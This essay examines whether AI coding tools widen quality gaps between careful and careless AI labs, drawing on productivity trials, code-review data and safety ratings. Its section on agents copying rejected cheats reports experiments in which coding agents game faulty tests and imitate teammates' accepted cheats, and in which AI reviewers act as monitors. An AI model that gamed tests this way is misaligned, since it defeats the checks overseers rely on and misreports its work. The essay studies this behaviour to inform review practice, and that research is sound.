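In mid-2025, 61% of respondents never used AI in what DORA calls agent mode, where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. Most used chatbots or tools that complete a line of code, so a person usually saw each suggestion before accepting it. At the leading labs, agents now do much of the work. This shift could make good practice matter more, since a weak team would have nobody watching the agents. But the practices in the survey could also become less useful if they depend on a person who understands each change.

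AI labs can also fail in different ways from the teams surveyed. The typical respondent worked on an eight-year-old service, and DORA's instability measure covers problems that users notice and engineers then repair. Much of a lab's most important code has no outside users. A mistake in a test for dangerous abilities may make a model look safer than it is without causing an outage or a complaint. A lab could therefore have very low instability by DORA's measure and still miss the faults that matter most.

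The seven practices also leave out much of what separates a careful lab from a careless one. None of them covers whether a junior engineer can stop a release, whether people report hazards when doing so slows their work, or whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts. AI may amplify these habits too, but DORA's results give no direct evidence either way.

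## What do randomized trials show about who gains from AI?

DORA's respondents chose how much AI to use, so heavy users may have differed from light users before either group tried the tools. A randomized trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing who gets AI, or which tasks a person may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including unmeasured traits. Any difference in results then comes from AI or chance, and a confidence interval indicates how much chance could explain.

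Randomized trials are less good at showing who gains most. Researchers can't randomly assign experience or skill, so if novices gain more than experts, the reason might be their age, their jobs or another trait common among novices. Comparing the groups also takes much more data. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of novices and experts and gives AI to half of each group. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' gains is then twice as wide as the margin on the average gain. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many people, so researchers need four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average gain as they need to detect the average gain itself. They need 16 times as many to detect a difference half that size.

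### METR's trial of early 2025

In the best-known trial, mentioned earlier, AI slowed developers down without their noticing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this METR trial of 16 developers, who worked on large, mature open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. Listing the jobs first mattered because AI can increase the number of lines of code or pull requests without getting more done.

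The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which are now several generations old. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size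 of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

All 16 developers were highly experienced, so the trial cannot compare strong developers with weak ones. But AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best, which suggests that it helps least where a person already knows most, though the sample is too small to be sure. The pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, perhaps because these projects have strict standards and the developers fixed the AI's mistakes before anyone merged the code. If so, fixing those mistakes took the developers extra time, and less careful people might have finished sooner but let more mistakes through.

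### Why METR distrusts its newer results

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

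METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that these figures understate the gain. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Other people refused to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who switched to another task while an agent worked also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

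Withheld tasks can make a trial greatly underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI saves half the time on a third of them and 5% on the rest. Overall, AI saves 20% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds the third on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

The missing people matter for AI labs too, because the heaviest users of AI are probably the most like the labs' own staff. In a separate, non-randomized analysis, METR (2026) examined records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that the tool sped up the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, because people give agents tasks that suit agents and would not have done all of those tasks by hand.

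The follow-up does not clearly show whether new or returning developers gained more. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where the first trial gave reason to expect larger gains. Their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers', but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Who gained in the companies' own trials

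Earlier trials found that AI made people faster. Companies that made or used the tools took part in all of them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes METR's first trial as the earliest independent one it covers.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers add a logging service to existing code, half of them with Google's AI tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. The companies gave a random subset of 4,867 developers an assistant that completes code as they type.

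The p-values in the table are the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if none really existed.

| Trial | Average effect of AI | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 56% less time (interval 21% to 89% less) | Less experienced programmers (p = 0.06) |
| Paradis and colleagues | About 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) | Possibly senior engineers, but easily chance (p = 0.71) |
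| Cui and colleagues | 26% more tasks completed (about 6% to 46% more) | Less experienced developers |

The combined company trials give the best evidence that AI helps less experienced developers more than experienced ones, because they are by far the largest. But less experienced developers were also more likely to start using the tool, which may explain part of their larger gain. The trials also measured output by the number of pull requests, which can rise if people split the same work into smaller pieces.

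Peng and colleagues estimate that Copilot saved programmers about eight minutes less for each extra year of experience, but only 70 of the 95 participants finished the task and counted towards the result. Paradis and colleagues suggest that senior engineers may gain more from AI, though their trial was barely large enough to measure the average effect. There is some evidence from both trials that people who spend more hours a day coding gain more, and it is stronger in Peng's trial of freelancers than in Paradis's trial at Google.

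Trials in which novices gain most don't show that AI will narrow the gap between labs, because they measured speed or output. The freelancers and Google engineers finished a task when their code passed a set of tests, and none of the three results shows how many faults got past the tests. If AI speeds up weaker performers more while their checks stay as poor, the gap in faults grows, as it did in the earlier example when lab B's output rose more than lab A's.

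### When AI helps the weak and when it harms them

Outside software, several studies found that AI helps weaker workers most. In one of the best known, which was not a randomized trial, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises this study and a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang as showing that the gains went mainly to less experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cautioned in *Generative AI at work* that AI's advice may differ in value where a product or its environment changes rapidly, as it does at AI labs.

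In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues found the opposite among small businesses in Kenya. They recruited 640 entrepreneurs, who ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half, chosen at random, got a business adviser on WhatsApp that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest got ordinary training guides. The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

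These results are a clear example of amplification. In the earlier formula, b, the effect of AI on a weak performer, is about −10%. The effect on a strong performer is about +15%, so the interaction, d, is about +25 percentage points. The researchers assigned the adviser at random but did not assign the quality of the business, so the comparison still depends on who the strong performers were.

Weaker and stronger entrepreneurs asked the AI similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, reports that the weaker ones more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the stronger ones more often chose advice that fitted their circumstances. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial needed less of this judgement, because they could use 12 automatic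 tests to check whether their code worked.

So the results may depend on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how well the user can spot one. A simple formula shows how these could combine:

net gain = p × G − (1 − p) × (1 − j) × L

Here p is the share of the AI's suggestions that are good, G is what the user gains from a good one, j is the chance that the user rejects a bad one, and L is the loss from following a bad one. Suppose a weaker worker gains 10 from a good suggestion and rejects 20% of bad ones. A stronger worker gains only 4, because they already had most of the good ideas, but rejects 90% of bad ones.

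| Share of good suggestions | Loss from a bad one | Weaker worker's net gain | Stronger worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 20 | −3 | 1 |
| 90% | 200 | −7 | 1.6 |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce both patterns. The weaker worker gains more when the AI is usually right and mistakes do little harm, and loses when it is often wrong. The last row, which is the most relevant to AI labs, shows that even an AI that is right 90% of the time harms the weaker worker when mistakes are serious enough. Better models should therefore tend to narrow the gap, while giving them more dangerous or important work should tend to widen it.

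The formula leaves out the time people spend checking AI output. Checking was a large part of the burden for the developers in METR's first trial, who could spot bad suggestions but had to read and repair many of them.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) tested more directly whether judgement matters. The researchers gave 179 students at Texas A&M University three days to learn how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except large language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. Students who were better at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers gained significantly more from AI, but those with better grades or more prior knowledge did not.

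This result deserves some caution. Twenty students dropped out of the group without AI and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the students who remained may have differed between groups. The paper is also inconsistent about how it measured skill with AI. It lists this among the skills students rated themselves on, but later says that the researchers inferred it from behaviour.

Anand and Idan also tested whether guidance could make up for weak skills. They gave some beginners who used ChatGPT a plan of which topics to study and in what order. These beginners scored 45% on average, against 38% for beginners without a plan, and their scores varied less. The plan seemed to help most where skill with AI was low, although the evidence for both effects is weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. If the same holds in companies, a lab could help its weaker teams by telling them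 how to check AI's work, but would gain little by telling them to spend longer on it.

Experience with the tools may help too. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude succeed much more often than newcomers. But in METR's first trial, developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and the Google trial found no clear advantage for frequent users of AI. General programming experience may matter more. Research by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, cited by He and colleagues, found that experienced developers were best able to evaluate, debug and check AI's code, and that access to AI widened their lead.

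### Can AI weaken the judgement it requires?

People may also lose some of this judgement, or never acquire it, if AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 software engineers, mostly junior (InfoQ, 2026), who were learning Trio, an unfamiliar programming library. The engineers completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

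The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance, and averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. The company's researchers had focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise AI that writes code.

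Quiz scores varied widely with how participants used AI. The Decoder reports that the researchers identified six patterns from screen recordings, three of which were associated with scores between 24% and 39%. Participants who left all the coding to the AI finished fastest and scored 39%. A manager who looked only at speed would therefore have rewarded one of the habits that are worst for oversight. But participants chose how to use the AI, so people who already understood less may have relied on it more.

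The experiment covered only two tasks and a quiz, and tested people who were learning something new, so it does not show that senior researchers forget how to debug. The risk for a lab is greater among new staff and in new areas where nobody is an expert yet. If a careful lab makes its staff explain the code they submit and a careless one does not, the gap in judgement between their staff could widen over several years, even if both labs use the same models.

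However, weaker understanding doesn't necessarily lead to worse code. In a controlled experiment, Borg, Hewett and colleagues had developers extend code that other people had written with or without AI. They found no sign that the code written with AI was harder to maintain, according to He and colleagues. This is evidence against the fear that AI always makes code harder for the next developer to work with, but it is weaker evidence about an AI lab's research code, where a mistake can give a wrong result without making the code harder to change.

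### Why labs should not trust their own impressions

The developers in METR's first trial were quite good at predicting which of their tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6, with or without AI, where 1 would be perfect. But they were wrong about whether AI made the work faster or slower. Experts were wrong about this too. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine-learning specialists, some of them from leading AI labs, predicted 38%.

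People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In Peng and colleagues' trial, participants guessed on average that Copilot made them 35% more productive, although it cut the time the task took by more than half. Those who had used Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who had only watched a one-minute video about it, so using it apparently taught them little about how much it helped. A lab cannot correct its staff's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount, because people have both overestimated and underestimated the benefit.

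Asking workers how much AI increases the value of their work, rather than their speed, would help somewhat. The 349 technical workers in METR's survey reported a threefold gain in speed, but their median estimates of the gain in value were at most twofold. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR advises AI companies to ask about value, survey managers or productivity specialists, and include enough people. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 participants each.

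Developers are probably less likely to notice when they misjudge safety than when they misjudge speed. They can check an estimate of speed against a clock, but a fault that gets past review may go unnoticed for months. If the same pattern holds for safety, a lab's staff may know which of their projects are risky and still be wrong about whether AI has made those projects riskier. They might see the AI catch several bugs and conclude that their code is safer, without knowing how many bugs it added. To find out, a lab would need to count faults, ideally with the counting done by people who did not build the system.

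### A trial that would test amplification

None of these trials tests whether AI widens the gap between labs. The researchers assigned AI to tasks or people and did not change how organisations review their work. The Kenyan trial comes closest because it compared strong and weak businesses, but businesses such as clothing shops don't review code, and their revenue is a poor guide to how an AI lab would handle dangerous faults.

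A proper test would vary both AI use and care. Researchers could recruit several hundred software teams, including some at AI labs, and randomly assign each team to light or heavy use of AI agents. They would also randomly assign each team to keep its usual review or adopt a stricter rule, such as requiring that a second person be able to explain every change before it is merged. They would have to assign whole teams, because colleagues share code and reviewers. They could then plant faults of known severity, count how many each team misses, and remove them before release. Ordinary records can't provide this count because they omit faults that nobody finds.

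Suppose teams with their usual review miss 50% of the planted faults when they use little AI and 70% when they use a lot, while teams with stricter review miss 20% and 25%. Heavier AI use then raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points under usual review and by 5 under stricter review, so d is −15 points. The miss rate under usual review also rises from 2.5 to 2.8 times the rate under stricter review, so AI would have amplified the difference on both measures.

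METR's experience suggests that few teams would agree to give up AI. Researchers could instead limit how many changes a team's agents can submit each week. A trial that let every team use AI freely and varied only the review rule would measure c + d, the benefit of stricter review in teams that use AI. That would help a lab decide how much review to do, but it would not show whether AI had made review more important.

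Even the full trial would test only teams, and generalizing from teams to labs is a large step. There are too few leading labs to randomize, and researchers cannot randomly assign whether a chief executive will stop a profitable project. A strict team may also behave differently in a careless company than in one where managers support it.

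## What happens to review and testing when AI multiplies output?

Suppose a team submits 150 changes a week and has time to review 200. A team that takes review seriously and one that sees it as a formality could look alike under these conditions, because neither has to choose between reading a change and releasing it on time.

AI then multiplies the team's output by 3.1, to 465 changes a week. More people help review, so the team can now read 1.5 times as many changes, or 300 a week. That leaves 165 changes a week that nobody has time to read. The team can hold them back, give them to an AI reviewer or approve them unread.

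To compare these choices, suppose one change in ten contains a fault, people catch 80% of the faults in the changes they read, and the AI reviewer catches 50%.

| Response | Changes released per week | Escaped faults per week | Escaped faults per 100 changes | Share read by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 150 | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| Hold back the excess | 300 | 6 | 2 | 100% |
| AI reviews the excess | 465 | 14.3 | 3.1 | 65% |
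| Approve the excess unread | 465 | 22.5 | 4.8 | 65% |

Two teams can use the same AI, have equally good reviewers, and have had identical results before AI, yet now differ in quality. If one holds back the changes it has no time to review and the other approves them unread, the second lets through 2.4 times as many faults per change. The difference comes from their priorities, which did not affect results when reviewers had spare time.

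The difference in practice may not appear in the teams' records. If the second team logs every approval as a review, both teams will report that a person reviewed every change.

An AI reviewer would narrow the gap between the two teams. The team that used to approve its excess changes unread would drop from 22.5 escaped faults a week to 14.3, while the team that used to hold such changes back would rise from 6 to 14.3 if it started releasing them after AI review.

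Holding back is also the hardest policy to keep up. After ten weeks, 1,650 changes would be waiting, and reading them would take more than five weeks. In practice the team would have to tell its engineers and their agents to produce less, and accept about a third fewer releases than a rival that reads less.

### A company that set out to double its output

The growth rates in this example come from He and colleagues, who studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI coding tools.

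The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's labels. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They estimate that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers cannot tell how much of it came from AI.

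The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by AI | 19% | 84% |

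The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment than before. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer faced perhaps three and a half times as many lines. Reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment, but they probably did not read all of it as closely as before.

The company in the example used all three responses. At first, changes piled up. Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. This threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak, then fell to about 73, mainly because fewer changes joined that queue. AI reviewed most of the code, and late in the study the company began letting automated systems approve some changes. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it did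 not measure this change in who reviewed the code.

### Did quality hold?

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because something broke, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. That share should have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

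That seems right but incomplete. If the revert rate stays flat while volume triples, the number of reverts nearly triples, which is the "mere scaling" in the earlier two-lab example.

The revert rate may also not reflect a decline in quality. It leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and when AI makes repairs easier, engineers have less reason to undo a bad change because they can fix it with another one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that AI had multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and all their pull requests by 1.8. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

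So there are at least three possible explanations for why reverts stayed flat. AI reviewers may have caught what people stopped catching, the lost human comments may rarely have prevented reverts, or faults may be building up undetected. Records of outages and of bugs found months later would help distinguish these explanations, though at an AI lab they still might not reveal flawed safety tests.

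Results from open-source software are similar. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no robust rise in bug-related activity after projects adopted AI, and the results of their automated tests stayed stable. It also found no clear evidence that projects tested more. DORA's survey, by contrast, linked heavier AI use to more failed releases. Its respondents reported their own failures, while the other two studies used records from code repositories, and each method can miss problems that the other detects. Together, the three studies suggest that a collapse in quality is unlikely but a moderate decline is still quite possible.

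### Why so much new code never becomes a release

Many software teams seem to be held up at the later stages of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

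The pattern fits a production process in which people remain the weak link. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with one step and equal weights,

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

where 1 is the level before AI. If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. But if human work also doubles, output jumps to 2.27.

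Review is an obvious place for a lab to look for speed. A lab can double the number of changes its staff review by training more reviewers, or by having the same reviewers spend half as long on each change. Production figures would look the same either way, at least until faults missed in the shorter reviews surfaced.

In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends companies move people and money to the later stages. A lab that does this can gain speed without lowering its standards. A lab that only buys more coding agents soon gains almost nothing, and its managers may start to see review as the problem.

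The small rise in releases does not prove that people were carefully holding code back, though, because AI writes longer code for the same job and developers may pack more changes into each release. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from app downloads and ratings, and their data leave out companies' internal software, which would include most of an AI lab's research code.

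### Do some projects review far less than others?

The most direct test available of whether the gap is widening would be to follow many AI organisations and check whether those with weak review before AI fell further behind. Bodkin and colleagues have suitable data from 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compare early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Between the two periods, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%.

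People typically reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI and a smaller share of those with them, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears after weighting each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests. In June 2026, for example, people reviewed 71% of all AI pull requests and 79% of the others, but both figures were 78% with contributor weighting.

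The low review rates must therefore be concentrated in repositories with many AI pull requests per core contributor. One would expect this if reviewers run out of time, though these projects may also differ in other ways.

The contrast is sharper for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet accounts, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The researchers chose them by volume alone, so some may use simple automation instead of AI agents. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but less than 30% by spring 2026 and 20% in June. Meanwhile, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%.

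Most of this fall happened outside established projects. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June. The published figures imply a rate of about 13% in the other repositories. The gap between projects grew mainly because newer or less regularly active ones arrived with little human review. If AI labs follow the same path, the careless labs may increasingly be new companies that never had a habit of review, while older labs change more slowly.

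Bodkin and colleagues do not break their results down by organisation, so this is the closest their paper comes to testing whether the gap widens. Someone could go further with the same public data by sorting the organisations by their review rates in early 2024 and following each group. They would need to repeat this for a period before AI as a check, because organisations with unusually high rates in one quarter tend to fall back in the next anyway. Even then, the results would cover only public code, and the leading labs do most of their work in private.

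Another set of GitHub data, however, shows human review of merged agent-written code becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. This suggests that projects were careless with a new tool at first and then became more careful.

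Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code only if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reader. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written pull requests were examined only by their author. If the developer counts as the author instead, agents' code gets less independent review than people's code.

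Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for explanations in developers' accounts. They used AI to help label 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, and built a theory from them. Its main claim is that AI's effect on software quality depends on how a team organises review and what its reviewers know. This is close to the amplifier claim, but it is based on what developers believe and still needs testing.

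Organisations already have opposite policies on human code review. Some, such as the Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, require human review of every change, while the software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Both examples come from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

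### What AI reviewers can and cannot see

If people cannot review all the output, AI may have to review much of it. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who used AI for review, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it made them worse. Most also said it made their reviews faster.

Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% of respondents said more often than before and 19% said less often. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, so those with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

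The bigger worry is that an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose the coding AI's own checks catch 80% of its faults, and the reviewer would catch half of any random set. If the faults they miss are unrelated, the reviewer catches half of the remainder and 10% of the original faults get through. If the reviewer can catch only faults that the coding AI also catches, it finds none of the remainder and 20% get through, though the lab's records would show two checks in both cases.

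Some blind spots come from missing knowledge, which a more capable model might also lack. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI often does not know how the parts of a large, old codebase fit together. In one case, an AI-written change fixed a problem but introduced a fault in how nearly everyone viewed their email, and the team noticed only after merging it. A second model reviewing the same few files could easily have missed the fault too.

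Human reviewers can also rely less on who submitted the code when AI writes it. They used to read a trusted colleague's work more lightly than a beginner's, but now they often cannot tell how much of a change the colleague has understood. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify their changes, and 26% said less often. Respondents rated organisational support and better preparation by authors among the most helpful remedies. For example, authors can run an AI review and address its comments before asking a person to look. A careful lab is more likely to insist on such steps, since they slow authors down to save reviewers' time.

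### When agents copy a rejected cheat

Review can also affect what agents do next, because agents in a team often read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to get past a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting correct code that failed it, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

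When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, probably because it showed them a method that worked, even though it was marked as rejected. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

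This suggests that strict review alone does not keep a careful lab safe. The reviewer stopped nearly every cheat, and agents copied cheats much less often than when the system accepted them. But agents kept producing new cheats, so the lab depended on its reviewer almost never making a mistake. If 34% of submissions are cheats and the reviewer passes one cheat in 172, it wrongly accepts about one in every 500 submissions. For the team with 465 changes a week, that would be roughly one accepted cheat a week, and most agents that saw it might then copy it. Real work would produce far fewer cheats, since honest code can pass every test in most tasks.

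The choice of model may matter as much as the review. Vaid used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, for most of the experiments. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This does not show that one company's models are reliably safer. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

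Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

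Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. A lab could limit the spread of cheating by restarting its agents often, though it would lose some of what they had learned about the job.

The reviewer recognised almost every cheat even though it was the same model as the agents that cheated, so a model can notice misconduct that it would itself commit. But these cheats broke an explicit rule. When an experiment contains a subtle error that breaks no rule, a reviewer from the same model family may miss it just as the author did.

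### Making researchers explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that, as well as checking the code, independent experts check how well researchers understand their own work. In these comprehension audits, the experts would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the lab trains its models, and question the people responsible for it at short notice for up to about 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer.

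Between them, the researchers must be able to explain in depth how the work was designed, what the code does and why they made their main decisions. They must also be familiar with the results, but they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which the whole field understands poorly. If they can't meet these requirements, the lab must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, their unit loses its authority to release anything.

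One of the paper's fictional examples shows what ordinary review could miss. A team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. People have reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. The team leader tells the auditors that the system excludes runs that stop early. A colleague then reads the code and finds that it gives those runs the median score for whatever they failed to complete. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one, and nobody on the team knows whether this has happened.

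The auditors would check only a sample. If a share f of the lab's work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if 25% of the work would fail, and 90 audits if 5% would. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single dangerous experiment that nobody understood, unless auditors know where to look.

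Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections to audits. Researchers might cram for an audit, so auditors give little notice and ask follow-up questions. Staff might take the blame for decisions made above them, so the lab cannot punish individuals for a failed audit. Their answers are weaker on independence and competition. Auditors who need a lab's money or permission may be lenient, and a lab racing its competitors may weaken the audits. The paper's strongest remedy for competitive pressure is outside rules that hold competing labs to common standards.

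Another objection is that understanding does not guarantee good research. In the paper's second fictional example, an engineer draws a poor conclusion from a strange result but still passes, because they can explain what happened and see the mistake when questioned. Some AI researchers would also reject the premise, since they hope to automate research completely and have AI check it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that such checks are good enough.

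No lab has tried the audits. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's staff time, not counting the time to give the auditors access and teach them how the lab works. That is little for a company with thousands of employees. Failed audits would be a larger burden, because under the full scheme they would stop releases. A lab whose researchers have stopped reading their code could face long delays, so if the audits stay voluntary, the labs that need them most will have the strongest reason to refuse. Labs whose researchers still understand their code would lose little by agreeing.

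## How far apart are the labs on safety, and has the distance grown?

No lab publishes how many faults get past its checks, so outsiders mostly compare labs by their practices. The fullest comparison is the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the source of the grades mentioned earlier. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

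The six domains contain 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts test a model before its release and whether staff can safely report concerns. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them within each domain, and then averages the domain scores.

Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came fourth with 1.32, followed by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) with 0.88, Alibaba Cloud with 0.87, xAI with 0.65, DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33. The largest gap between consecutive scores is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta, so it makes some sense to divide the labs into three leaders and a trailing group.

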